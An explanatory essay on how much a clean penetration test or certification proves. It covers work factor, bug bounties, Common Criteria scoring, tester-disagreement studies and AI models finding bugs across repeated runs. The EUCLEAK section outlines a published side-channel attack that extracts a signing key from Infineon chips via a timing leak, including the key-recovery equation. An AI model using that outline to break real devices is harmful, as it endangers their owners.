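The *work factor* of a system is the time, skill, money and equipment someone needs to break it. *Adversary Work Factor as a Metric for Information Assurance* (Schudel and Wood, 2000) proposed it as a measure of security. Bellevue University quotes their hypothesis that work factor can be quantified and gives valuable insight into the relative strengths and weaknesses of complex systems. Suppose a red team needs 40 hours to reach the hospital's patient database, and an equally skilled team needs 100 hours after the hospital adds a second barrier. The barrier appears to have added 60 hours of work, though with only two teams some of the difference may be luck.

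If the second team gives up after 100 hours, the hospital learns only that this team would have needed longer, not that every similar team would fail within 100 hours. Suppose such teams need 400 hours on average to find a way in, and the time varies at random as in Anderson's example. A 100-hour test will then come back clean 78% of the time. But if 100 equally able groups later attack for 100 hours each, about 22 of them will get in.

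A test as long as the expected attack is too short. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other information needs a clean test ten times as long as the attack to be 91% sure that one such attack will fail. This third view was supposed to avoid such estimates, but a buyer who wants to know what an attacker could do, rather than what the testers did, still needs them.

### An unclaimed reward

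Hours are hard to compare between people, so some researchers measure work factor in money. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined a system's *cost to break* as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief motivated by money, as long as the thief can't reuse the attack on ten or more victims.

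Schechter proposed finding the cost to break a product by offering rewards. If a company offers $5,000 for a working attack on a rival's product and somebody sells it one, the rival's cost to break is at most $5,000, since a criminal could have bought the same attack for that amount. To show that its own product is stronger, the company offers a reward for every flaw that anyone reports, as in a bug bounty, and repairs each flaw until the reports stop. If a $20,000 reward then goes unclaimed, Schechter would conclude that the cost to break is at least $20,000, since anyone who could find a flaw for less would have profited by reporting it.

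A company that starts with a high reward may overpay for many easy flaws. Schechter suggested starting with a low reward and raising it over time. A tester who can find a flaw for $3,000 has little reason to wait for the reward to reach $10,000, because another tester may report it first.

Unlike a penetration test, an open reward can attract a specialist whom the company would never have thought of hiring. But a reward can also go unclaimed because nobody tried. Researchers may not have heard of the offer, may not trust the company to pay, or may assume from the product's reputation that it is too secure to be worth their time.

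The inference also fails if another buyer pays more. Someone who can sell a flaw to a criminal for $50,000 will not report it for $20,000, so the reward goes unclaimed, just as it would if there were no flaw. Schechter's argument covers criminals who offer less than the reward. He also considered a finder who sells the same flaw cheaply to several buyers, and replied that any of them could then report it anonymously and collect the reward. But buyers who value secrecy more than the reward would not report it. So an unclaimed $20,000 reward is good evidence about the price of a flaw only if capable people looked, expected to be paid and had no better offer.

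Even a reliable estimate of what an attack costs has to be compared with what the attacker stands to gain. In one example from *Cybersecurity Strategies*, an attacker has about a 25% chance of defeating the protection around intellectual property worth $30,000, at an expected cost of up to $7,895. The expected gain is at most $7,500, so an attacker who commits to the whole attempt loses money on average. An attacker who stops once the most promising period has passed may still come out ahead, so the protection may not deter someone who plans to stop then.

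### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, rates the effort an attack requires. An independent laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body issues the certificate. The standard has five levels of vulnerability assessment, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At higher levels, the evaluators search more thoroughly and the product has to resist attackers with more "attack potential".

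To calculate the attack potential, an evaluator gives an attack points for the time it takes, the attacker's expertise, the knowledge of the product it requires, the opportunity to reach the product, and the equipment. More points mean a harder attack. In the general scoring table of the 2017 edition of the evaluation methodology, the thresholds are:

| Level | Attacker the product must resist | The product fails if an attack works with |
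|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | 9 points or fewer |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | 13 points or fewer |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 19 points or fewer |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 24 points or fewer |

Suppose the hospital wants to buy a device that encrypts the traffic between its clinics, and an evaluator discovers the following attack:

| Factor | What the attack takes | Points |
|---|---|---|
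| Elapsed time | Seven weeks | 7 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public documents only | 0 |
| Opportunity | Three days beside the device | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised laboratory equipment | 4 |
| **Total** | | **21** |

With 21 points, the attack is too hard for a Moderate attacker but not for a High one. The device therefore fails at AVA_VAN.5, but it can still pass at AVA_VAN.4 if the evaluators find no easier attack.

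Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), a later edition of the methodology, describes the work at the top level. The evaluators search public sources and the product's design documents for possible weaknesses, test them, and record each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it. They also outline their approach, the configurations they tested and the depth of the testing. A clean penetration-test report needs the same account of effort. The evaluators do not have to look for flaws that only an attacker beyond High could exploit. If they find one anyway, they report it as a "residual vulnerability", and the product can still earn its certificate.

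The evaluators found no attack within the limit, but their verdict is that the product resists an attacker with High attack potential. This goes further than what they observed, because it also covers attacks that no evaluator thought of. The points measure how hard a known attack is, so they cannot show whether an easier one exists.

The European Union's certification scheme, EUCC, groups these levels into two assurance levels, "substantial" for products evaluated at AVA_VAN.1 or 2 and "high" for those at AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5. A product with a "high" certificate may have had to resist only an Enhanced-Basic attacker, so a buyer also needs to check the AVA_VAN number. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified a family of security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon as "EUCC High with component AVA_VAN.5" (BSI, 2025) and gave another Infineon family the same rating (BSI,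 2026).

Some kinds of product have their own scoring rules. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adapts the method to smartcards and similar devices, so the 21 points above would not apply to a smartcard. The current version dates from December 2025. For choosing a level, ENISA has a method for whole sectors of the economy that takes account of information about the likely attackers. The hospital would also have to judge who is likely to attack it, and a certificate is of little use if that judgement is wrong.

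### A flaw that survived about 80 evaluations

Infineon's security chips keep a secret key and use it to sign messages without revealing it. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, showed how to extract that key from a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to online accounts. The attacker opens the case, holds a probe above the chip for a few minutes while it signs, and then analyses the recordings. Roche's analysis took about 24 hours, and he expected more engineering to bring it under one hour.

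For each signature, the chip picks a secret random number *k* and calculates a public number *r* from it. If *h* is a digest of the message, *d* the secret key and *N* a fixed public number, the other half of the signature is

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*.

Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange this to get the key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*.

Infineon's software calculated *k*⁻¹ with a version of Euclid's algorithm, a method for finding common divisors. The steps took slightly different times for different numbers, and the timing was visible in the chip's electromagnetic signal. Infineon had disguised *k* by multiplying it by another random number, but that number was small enough for Roche to find by trying the possibilities.

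Roche estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and gone unnoticed through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. His breakdown totals 77 certifications, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs (chips whose uses include protecting a computer's start-up) and AVA_VAN.5 for the rest. He demonstrated the full attack on two products and found strong signs of the same weakness in two more. He suspected that the flaw affected every chip running Infineon's own cryptographic software. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this.

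If all 77 evaluations covered the flaw and each had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all would miss it was about 2%. So either each evaluation had a very small chance of finding it, or the evaluators shared a blind spot. Roche's account gives some support to the second explanation. He quotes earlier researchers who considered this version of Euclid's algorithm safe in such uses, and he knew of no previous attack of this kind on it. The 77 certifications also covered only 19 chip models, so many were repeat evaluations of similar products. The clean evaluations therefore probably represent far fewer than 77 independent searches.

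### The defenders' reply

The manufacturers that used the chips answered that the attack was difficult. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rated the flaw moderate, at 4.9 on the standard ten-point severity scale. The attacker needs physical possession of the YubiKey, specialised equipment and knowledge of the target accounts. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) made the same argument for another login key and stressed the expertise required. Roche himself advised people to keep using the affected devices, because they protect against fake login pages, a far more common danger.

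Independent evidence suggests that the attack was hard. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group tried to reproduce it for a client. The team had two weeks, built its own probe and used Roche's published work as a guide. It captured the signal and could make out the revealing details, but ran out of time before recovering a key. Kondziela called the Infineon chip one of the hardest targets available.

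This is a good answer for someone protecting an ordinary email account, but a weaker defence of the certificates, because an attacker with High attack potential is supposed to have expertise and specialised equipment. Roche put the cost of an adequate setup at about €10,000, including the computer. His project took two years, though with long pauses. Defenders of the certificates could argue that an attack requiring so much research was beyond the certified level, and that the certificates were therefore correct.

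BSI's response suggests otherwise for at least some of the products. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI issued new certificates for three Infineon TPMs with updated software because they apparently met the security criteria only with the update. If so, the earlier evaluators missed a flaw and reached the wrong verdict about resistance.

German identity cards had used Infineon chips from the affected series, but heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that BSI concluded the attack does not work on the cards. The flaw requires both the chip and Infineon's cryptographic software, and German identity documents do not combine the two. The work factor for the same chip can therefore differ greatly between products, so a buyer has to check which combination of chip and software the laboratory evaluated.

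In this case, many evaluators did work on these chips and failed to break them, but it did not follow that no comparable attacker could break them.

### Why the required effort falls

The first person to carry out an attack has to discover it, but later attackers can follow instructions. Roche needed two years, and Kondziela's team reproduced much of the attack in two weeks. A safe's rating falls less abruptly once a method for opening it is known, because a burglar still has to drill each safe. An attacker who turns a software flaw into a program can do most of the work once and reuse it against every later victim.

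Publishing an attack method can greatly lower the attack's total in the scoring table. Suppose the attack on the hospital's encryption device takes an expert seven weeks, and someone then releases a tool that lets a proficient technician do it in one. The time now scores 1 point instead of 7, and the expertise 3 instead of 6. The total drops from 21 to 12, so without any change to the device, it goes from being able to pass at AVA_VAN.4 to failing at AVA_VAN.3.

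Cheaper attacks also attract people who previously had too little to gain. In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda summarises a simple model by Carlini and colleagues, who studied how large language models affect the economics of cyberattacks. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the attack. If a program has 50 users and an attacker can take $100 from each, an attack that costs $20,000 to develop loses $15,000. If better tools cut the development cost to $2,000, it earns $3,000. The owner of such a program may have been right to expect only casual attackers when the testers gave their clean report, but that expectation may no longer hold a year later.

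Roche notes that manufacturers usually cannot update the cryptographic software on security chips already in use, so vulnerable devices stay vulnerable until their owners replace them. Certification bodies can, however, repeat the evaluation with newer knowledge. BSI's list of certified products, *Zertifizierte Produkte*, shows that it certified one of the Infineon families in October 2024 and again in April 2026. If a hospital relies on a clean penetration test from three years ago, the result reflects the tools and methods of that time, and the hospital would need to ask what the same twenty days of expert work could achieve today.

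## How much testers disagree about the same target

If one team fails to break into the hospital's website in twenty days, the result applies to other people only if testers are similar. Some of the best evidence on whether they are comes from the university network mentioned at the start. Lin and colleagues had ten professionals attack the same machines there and published every finding with its severity.

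### Ten professionals on one network

The university already scanned its roughly 8,000 machines for flaws every month and had strict rules on updating them. Each tester received a student-level account and a flat fee of $2,000, and could work actively for up to ten hours within four days, or about 4.5 seconds per machine. The testers were well qualified. Several had discovered critical flaws in software with hundreds of thousands of users, and one ran a penetration-testing firm.

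Together, the ten testers found 49 distinct valid flaws. The best two found 13 each, or 27% of the total. The median tester found 6.5 (13%), and the bottom two found 3 each (6%). These shares are too high, because the total leaves out any flaw that all ten missed.

Two flaws account for much of the agreement. Eight testers found that they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote console that required no password, and six found a flaw in a Dell server-management controller, which still had its factory password. The ten lists contain 69 valid findings, covering 49 different flaws. Excluding the two common flaws leaves 55 findings of 47 flaws, so at least 39 flaws were each found by only one tester. On average, two testers picked at random shared only about one flaw.

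Judging by the titles, the two testers with 13 findings each had none in common. One reported nine cases of outdated software with publicly known flaws. The other reported mostly faulty settings and flaws in web applications. A client who hired either one would have received a long, accurate report that left out nearly three quarters of what the group found. The totals also depend on how testers divide up their findings. One of these testers listed three generations of the same Dell controller as three flaws, while the other put several weaknesses in a login service under one heading.

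Some of the misses had little to do with ability. One strong tester noticed a directory server, logged it as "less interesting but still worth investigating later", and never went back. Other testers reported that anyone could read the directory, and one of them counted 27,000 users in it.

All ten testers missed a flaw in an older Dell controller, although six of them had found the same kind of flaw in a newer one. The older controller's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load its page, and the testers gave up. The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS, an AI system they had built, and both got in by using a command-line tool with certificate checking switched off. So the network had more than 49 flaws, and an eleventh tester who relied on a browser would probably have missed this one too.

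Lin and colleagues found no link between a tester's active time and success, which casts some doubt on measuring a test in hours. But they counted time as active only when the tester had typed within a three-minute window, so they missed part of the work of testers who started a scan and came back later for the results.

### One password, three severity ratings

Testers also disagreed about how serious the same flaw was. Three of them reported that the remote-console devices accepted a factory password. One rated this critical, one high, and one informational. The researchers graded it critical. One tester rated an unprotected remote-desktop service critical and another rated it low. The researchers graded it low.

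A client who read only the serious findings in the third tester's report would have missed a password that gave access to the university's machines.

### No clean report among the ten

All ten testers found at least one flaw that the researchers graded as critical. They all agreed that the network had serious problems but disagreed about what those problems were.

The detection probability *d* therefore depends on whether it refers to finding *any* serious flaw or a *particular* one. For any serious flaw, ten successes out of ten put the 95% lower bound on *d* at 74%, so a clean report from a similar tester would have been good evidence that a network was more secure than this one. For a particular flaw, *d* was often around one in ten. If a network has a 60% chance of containing one such flaw and no others, a clean report lowers that chance only to 57%.

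The agreement was also fragile. Two testers, including the one with the highest overall score, had only one critical finding, the factory password on the Dell controller. If the university had changed that password before the study, neither would have reported a critical flaw, unless they had used the time saved to find another. Their reports would still have included high-severity findings, so they would not have been clean. But a client comparing only critical flaws would have seen none from the top scorer and several from some of the others.

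The conditions probably exaggerated the disagreement. Ten hours is short for a penetration test, and with more time the lists would likely have overlapped more. If the university fixed any flaws between sessions, later testers could not have found them. The IT staff knew about the study and let through actions they would normally have blocked, which made the work easier than a real attack. The study covered one network and ten testers, too few to test the comparisons statistically.

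### Targets small enough to read in full

With 4.5 seconds per machine, testers will examine different machines. If this were the only cause of disagreement, they would agree about any target they could all examine completely.

Testers' results vary even when they examine the same target. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known flaws of three familiar types, including the one in the hospital's search box. None of the 30 found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference may come from how sure each person wants to be before reporting a flaw. A clean report from a cautious reviewer may leave out suspicions that a bolder one would have listed.

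Other experiments used even less code. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of a program that manages staff holidays. They did not say that the study was about security. One version of the program put whatever the user entered straight into a database query, and 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) noticed. The other version let an employee buy a negative number of extra days off, so that the employer paid the employee. Only 14 of 66 reviewers (21%) noticed that, although it takes no specialist knowledge to understand. (The paper's text gives 18%, which does not match its own counts.)

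The researchers then told the reviewers that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. According to *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, 13 of the 28 who had missed the database flaw now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number did. A few of the 13 had seen the problem the first time but had not been confident enough to mention it. Even with the warning, 60 of the 146 reviewers never found their flaw. Some of them mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the security flaw.

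A later experiment is a closer comparison to penetration testing because it told some reviewers to focus on security, as penetration testers already do. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 reviewers 160 lines of code with two flaws. The program could write users' private data into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break quickly. Among reviewers with no special instructions, 3% found the log problem and 21% found the use of MD5. Among those told to focus on security, the figures were 46% and 61%. Adding a checklist made no significant further difference, even one tailored to this code and these flaws.

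Roughly half of the reviewers who were looking for security flaws missed a flaw in 160 lines of code. They were developers reading code, and professional testers might do better. But the code was so short that its size can't explain the misses.

### When testers agree because they all miss

If a share *d* of reviewers find a flaw, two reviewers picked at random disagree about it with probability 2*d*(1 − *d*), because either one may be the one who finds it. The published detection rates give these figures:

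| Flaw | Share who found it | Chance that two reviewers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Remote console without a password (university network) | 80% | 32% |
| Database flaw in the holiday program | 65% | 46% |
| MD5, told to focus on security | 61% | 48% |
| Private data in the log, told to focus on security | 46% | 50% |
| Negative number of holiday days | 21% | 33% |
| Private data in the log, no instructions | 3% | 6% |

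Reviewers disagree most often when half of them find the flaw, and rarely when nearly all find it or nearly all miss it. Two uninstructed reviewers would agree about the error log 94% of the time, almost always because both had missed the problem.

Two tests of the same target may both come back clean because, like the scanner that never raises an alarm, they cannot detect its flaws. Two reports that list different flaws are more informative in one respect, because each shows that the other tester missed something.

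### One AI model, one hundred runs

Each person in these experiments reviewed the code once, or twice with a warning in between, so the experiments can't show how much one tester would vary from one attempt to the next. An AI model can start again from the same point any number of times, with no memory of earlier attempts.

Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, gave OpenAI's o3 model the same code and instructions 100 times. The code was about 3,300 lines from the part of Linux that shares files over a network. It contained a flaw Heelan had already found by hand, in which the program releases memory during a login and may then use it again. He estimated that he could explain the flaw to a colleague in ten minutes. He told o3 to look for this type of flaw and to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm.

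o3 found the flaw in 8 runs. It reported no bug in 66 and raised a false alarm in 28. (These add up to 102, so at least one of the published counts is slightly off.) Someone who ran the model once would most likely have received a clean result on flawed code. At a rate of 8%, it takes 36 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one hit.

Heelan then gave o3 a larger extract of about 12,000 lines containing the same flaw, and it found the flaw in 1 run out of 100. If that is the true rate, it would take 299 runs to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once, although a single success is a very rough basis for an estimate. The other reports from this test included a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about. Someone had to pick it out, since he put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

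The runs also differed on the fix. Heelan realised from o3's report on the new flaw that his own proposed fix for the old one was incomplete. When he went back to the earlier results, he saw that some runs had suggested the same inadequate fix and others had explained why it would not work.

He also tried two of Anthropic's models on the smaller extract. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in all 100. The gap between 8 and 3 could easily be chance. By the rule of three, Sonnet 3.5 finds this flaw in fewer than about 3% of runs. Someone who did not already know about this serious flaw could not have learned from Sonnet 3.5's runs whether it was there. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones should find such a flaw more often, but someone who runs a newer model only once still can't tell whether the result was luck.

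A follow-up test by Lin and colleagues has the same problem. They gave ARTEMIS hints of varying strength about flaws it had missed, with one run for each combination of flaw and hint. ARTEMIS found one web flaw with the strongest hint and with a weak one, but missed it with a medium one. With only single runs, that pattern could be due to chance.

### Luck and skill

Suppose half of all testers find a certain flaw on the hospital's website. Every tester might have an even chance of finding it, or half of them might know about this kind of flaw and always find it while the other half never do. If a hundred people each tested the site once, the results would look the same in both cases.

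If the first tester missed the flaw through bad luck, a second test by the same person cuts the hospital's chance of missing it from 50% to 25%. If the tester lacked the knowledge to find it, a second test by that person leaves the chance at 50%. Hiring a different tester, picked at random, cuts it to 25% in either case.

The o3 runs differed purely by luck, because the model, code and instructions were identical each time. The results for the holiday program look more like a mixture of luck and knowledge. Nearly half of those who had missed the database flaw found it after the warning, so they had known enough to find it and had not been looking. But 45 of the 66 people with the negative-number version missed the flaw both times, and for many of them another look would probably not have helped.

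Luck could explain more of the difference between testers on the university network than one might expect. If every tester had found flaws at random and at the same average rate, the variance of their totals (the average squared distance from the mean) would have been about equal to their mean of 6.9. The actual variance was 13.2, and luck alone would produce a spread at least that wide about one time in 20. However, one of the two top testers had done a good deal of reconnaissance before the ten hours began. If that tester is excluded, luck alone would produce a spread at least as wide as that among the others about one time in eight.

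Skill may also explain some of the difference. The four testers who rated their overall hacking ability at 8 out of 10 found 9.75 flaws on average, while the six who rated themselves 6 or 7 found 5. The group is small, and it includes the tester with the head start.

The size of the network probably explains much of why the ten lists had so little in common, and skill explains part of why some were longer. The hospital's appointments website is much smaller, and a tester can look at most of it in ten days, so two testers who disagree about it are more likely to have looked at the same page and noticed different things.

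## How method, tools and attention change what a tester finds

A tester who looks at a flawed page and reports nothing may have overlooked the flaw, skipped the part of the program that contains it, or never learned to recognise that kind of flaw. To tell these causes apart, researchers need a second method that reveals what the tester missed, as Finifter and Wagner (2011) had in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*.

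### One reviewer, one scanner and nine websites

Nine teams of professionals had each spent 30 hours building the same website for a programming contest, a small community where members take a personality test and look for people they might like. Finifter read the source code of all nine versions, about 21,000 lines in total. He spent as long on each as he thought a complete review needed, from 99 minutes to just over four hours. He and Wagner also ran Burp Suite Professional, a commercial scanner that attacks a website from outside, and checked its findings by hand.

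The reviewer found 71 flaws and the scanner found 39, for a total of 91 different flaws, with only 19 found by both. Eighteen of those 19 were in one version, which had no protection against cross-site scripting, a type of flaw that lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers. In the other eight versions, the two methods found 58 flaws, with one in common.

| Version | Reviewer | Scanner | Found by both |
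|---|---|---|---|
| Java, team 3 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Java, team 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| PHP, team 8 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Perl, team 5 | 30 | 21 | 18 |
| All nine versions | 71 | 39 | 19 |

A scan alone would have reported no flaws in team 9's version of the website, which had at least five. Finifter and Wagner did not rate severity, so some or all of the five may have been minor. By contrast, the reviewer missed nearly everything in team 3's version.

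The scanner had no chance of detecting seven of the flaws that only the reviewer found. These were unsafe ways of storing passwords, and a scanner that receives only a site's replies can't detect how the site stores passwords.

### Why the reviewer missed twenty flaws

Finifter and Wagner went through the 20 flaws that the scanner found and the reviewer did not:

- **Eight resembled flaws he had reported in the same version.** He evidently knew what to look for and overlooked these.
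- **Eight were in framework code**, the ready-made components on which the teams had built their sites. He had not read that code.
- **Four resembled nothing he had reported in that version.** He may have lacked the skill or knowledge to find them, though he may also have just overlooked them.

So lack of knowledge explains at most four of the 20 misses. This matters to clients who choose testers by their qualifications, which mainly protect against ignorance. Finifter was knowledgeable and had no deadline, but he still missed at least 12 of 83 flaws (14%) in the code he read. The true share is probably higher, since these figures leave out flaws that the scanner also missed.

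Each cause has a different remedy. Another careful reading might catch the eight lapses. Finifter would have had to read more code to find the eight flaws in the frameworks, because rereading the same code would not have revealed them. Someone with different experience might recognise the remaining four.

Haste does not seem to explain the lapses. In Finifter's study, slower reviews did not find noticeably more flaws than faster ones, although nine reviews are too few to rule out an effect. Attention may matter more in longer tests. One of the penetration testers Happe and Cito interviewed said that testing web applications can be monotonous and that motivation drops after three or four days. If other testers lose motivation in the same way, the second week of a test is less thorough than the first, and a clean report that lists only the number of days overstates the effort behind it.

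### Four methods on medical records

Reading code and scanning a website are only two of the available methods. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, tried four on electronic health record systems:

- In systematic manual testing, the tester writes out test cases in advance and then works through them.
- In exploratory manual testing, the tester improvises, guided by experience.
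- In dynamic scanning, a tool attacks the running program, as Burp did.
- In static analysis, a tool searches the source code for patterns that suggest flaws.

They found that no method discovered every type of flaw and that the methods mostly found different flaws. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on another system and reported more detail from the earlier work. In Tolven, one of the earlier systems, a tester explored for 15 hours and found nothing, while the dynamic scanner raised 22 valid alerts and static analysis raised 50. Some of these may have been minor or pointed to the same flaw, but a client who had bought only the exploratory test would have known about none of them.

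Elder and colleagues tested OpenMRS, a medical-records system that clinics and hospitals use in several countries. It has nearly four million lines of code. For the counts in this table, they used two dynamic scanners and two static analysers. The hourly rates come from a separate exercise in which teams of students tried every method.

| Method | Flaws found | More severe | Found by no other method | Flaws per hour |
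|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Dynamic scanning | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

The four methods found 1,033 distinct flaws, of which 1,003 were found by only one method. Static analysis shared just one flaw with the other methods, an error page that revealed details of the system. A tester who got a clean result from any one of these methods would have learned very little about what the other three might find.

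Static analysis found by far the most flaws, but Elder and colleagues classed 83% of them as less severe. Exploratory testing found more of the severe flaws than any other method. More than half of its 185 flaws were cross-site scripting, which students could find by typing a short script into a form and seeing whether it ran. The 62 students explored for three hours each, 186 hours in total, while dynamic scanning started from only six test cases, partly because one scanner crashed on longer inputs. The counts therefore don't show which method would find the most flaws with equal effort.

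The ranking by severity also depended on how Elder and colleagues rated one kind of flaw. The static analysers had rated 233 similar flaws as high or worse, while a dynamic scanner rated a flaw of the same kind as low. Elder and colleagues used the lower rating. With the higher one, static analysis would have had 375 severe flaws, more than twice as many as exploratory testing, instead of 142.

Even two tools of the same kind found mostly different flaws. One static analyser found 598 and the other 235, but only ten flaws were in both sets of results. In the category that includes the hospital's search box, one found 58 flaws and the other found none. Happe and Cito's interviewees also complained that similar tools gave different results, so they commonly run several for the same job and merge the results by hand.

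Running more tools takes more attention, because someone has to read the output. One of the dynamic scanners raised 2,862 alerts on OpenMRS, and only 9% were valid. One rule, meant to detect a flaw that lets visitors read files outside the website's own folder, produced 2,537 of the alerts. None of these pointed to such a flaw, but 53 happened to reveal something else. A tester who dismissed the whole batch after reading the first hundred could have missed those 53.

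### Why the hourly rates changed places

In the earlier study, dynamic scanning was the fastest method. It found 71 flaws per hour on one system and 22 on another, while exploratory testing never found more than 0.4 per hour. On OpenMRS, however, exploratory testing was the fastest and dynamic scanning the slowest.

Elder and colleagues suspect that much of the difference comes from how the studies counted flaws. On OpenMRS, 787 valid scanner alerts came from only 23 flaws, or about 34 alerts per flaw. The earlier study seems to have counted each alert as a separate flaw. It reported 710 flaws from scanning one system, which would be about 21 at the OpenMRS ratio.

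The rate also depends on who reads the results. The students found 1.17 flaws per hour with static analysis, but Elder and colleagues estimated their own rate at 18 to 32. The two groups worked under different instructions, so skill explains only part of the gap. Still, a report that gives only the method and the hours leaves out much of what determined the result.

### How experience directs a search

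Manual testers have to choose where to look. Votipka (2020), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, interviewed ten software testers and 15 hackers who look for flaws legally, some of them recruited through bug bounties. The two groups described much the same procedure. They gather information about a program, learn how it works, identify what an outsider can influence, and try different inputs. They repeat the last three steps until something looks wrong.

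According to Votipka, the testers and hackers differed in the variety of security experience they brought to this procedure. *Daniel Votipka*, Swiss Cyber Storm's summary of his talk on the study, gives this as the main reason they get different results. Six of the testers and 14 of the hackers said they recognise a flaw largely through intuition and knowledge of the system. If a program crashes, for example, one person sees an ordinary bug where another remembers a similar crash that led to a break-in.

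Happe and Cito's interviewees described where such intuition comes from. One former C programmer finds the errors he used to make. Others go straight to any page that accepts file uploads, or look for a flaw they have recently read about. Equally experienced testers may therefore start in different places, and the same tester may start somewhere else six months later.

Some people deliberately search where they think others have not. Seven of Votipka's hackers preferred to work by hand because they thought it gave them an advantage. One avoided fully automated tools because he assumed that large companies had already run them. Avoiding the tools makes sense for someone who is paid only for new findings, but if the company has not run them, he will miss the flaws that are easiest to find. The company therefore still needs to run its own scan, even if he finds nothing.

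The type of assignment also affects what testers look for. An interviewee told Happe and Cito that "you don't hunt for 0-days during an Active Directory assignment". A 0-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a company network. Testers on such an assignment look for known flaws and bad settings. A clean report on a hospital's internal network can therefore be good evidence about known flaws and bad settings, but almost no evidence about undiscovered flaws in Windows.

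These studies show how testers explain their work, but neither compared the interviewees' habits with the flaws they found, so they don't show how well the explanations predict results. Votipka also warns that experts may not fully recall what they do. The explanations do fit the results from the university network, where the ten professionals' lists overlapped little.

### What everyone would miss with the same checklist

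A shared checklist should make testers more alike if they differ because they get tired, check different parts of a system and remember different flaws. Happe and Cito found that web testers combine checklists with free exploration. The lists mostly derive from guides by OWASP, an organisation that publishes free advice on web security. But testing companies extend these lists and seldom publish their versions, so two companies that both test "against OWASP" may check different things. Happe and Cito's interviewees also thought internet-connected devices were too diverse for a single checklist.

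Elder and colleagues' study shows that a checklist can widen the range of flaws testers find. Its systematic testers based their tests on an OWASP standard, and two people carried out each test, with a third to settle disagreements. These tests found flaws in all nine of the OWASP risk categories that the study covered, while each of the other methods found flaws in seven. They also found 13 of the 17 severe flaws in how the system identifies its users, three more than the exploratory testers found. A clean result from such a list is also easier to interpret, because the client can see which 131 tests the system passed.

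The same study also shows how testers who share a checklist can miss the same flaws. Only five of the 131 tests concerned logging, the records that let an owner notice and reconstruct an attack. The systematic tests found three logging flaws, and the exploring students found nine others. Testers who used only the OpenMRS list would probably all miss those nine. In the earlier study by Austin and colleagues, 58 of 137 tests concerned logging, and Elder and colleagues suggest that this may be why systematic testing found more logging flaws there.

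Following a standard doesn't ensure full coverage either. Thirteen student teams wrote more than 390 test cases from the same OWASP standard, but many were duplicates because the teams generally chose the easier requirements. Elder and colleagues kept 86 of them and added 45 of their own. The final list covered only 63 of the 87 requirements that applied to the system.

Whether a standard helps depends partly on how many tests the client buys. Suppose a website could have ten kinds of flaw. A tester without a checklist looks for six of them, chosen at random, while a tester with the standard checklist always looks for the same eight.

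| Tests bought | Share of kinds covered with the standard | Average share covered without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 84% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% |

The standard is clearly better for a hospital that can afford only one test, but a hospital that buys three would do better with testers who choose for themselves, provided their choices are independent. If the standard is published, an attacker can also read it and concentrate on the two kinds of flaw it leaves out.

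Another way to make tests more consistent is to certify testers, which sets a minimum standard of competence but lets them choose their own methods. Certification should help most where testers lack knowledge, but lack of knowledge explains at most four of the 20 misses in Finifter's study. Certification can also leave gaps in knowledge, as NCSC's CHECK scheme does with specialist technologies.

A hospital with money for one ten-day test can use both a checklist and free exploration. It could ask the tester to spend the first four days on a published checklist, recording a result for every item, and the other six looking where they expect, from experience, to find weaknesses. If it orders another test the following year, it could use the same checklist with a different tester.

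## Systems that passed review and later proved flawed

Different groups have reviewed some widely used programs one after another, and a later group can find a flaw that an earlier one missed. The flaw counts as missed only if it existed at the time of the earlier review and was within that review's agreed scope.

### OpenVPN: two audits and a fuzzer

OpenVPN is a free program that sends a user's internet traffic through an encrypted tunnel. Two firms audited version 2.4 between December 2016 and April 2017.

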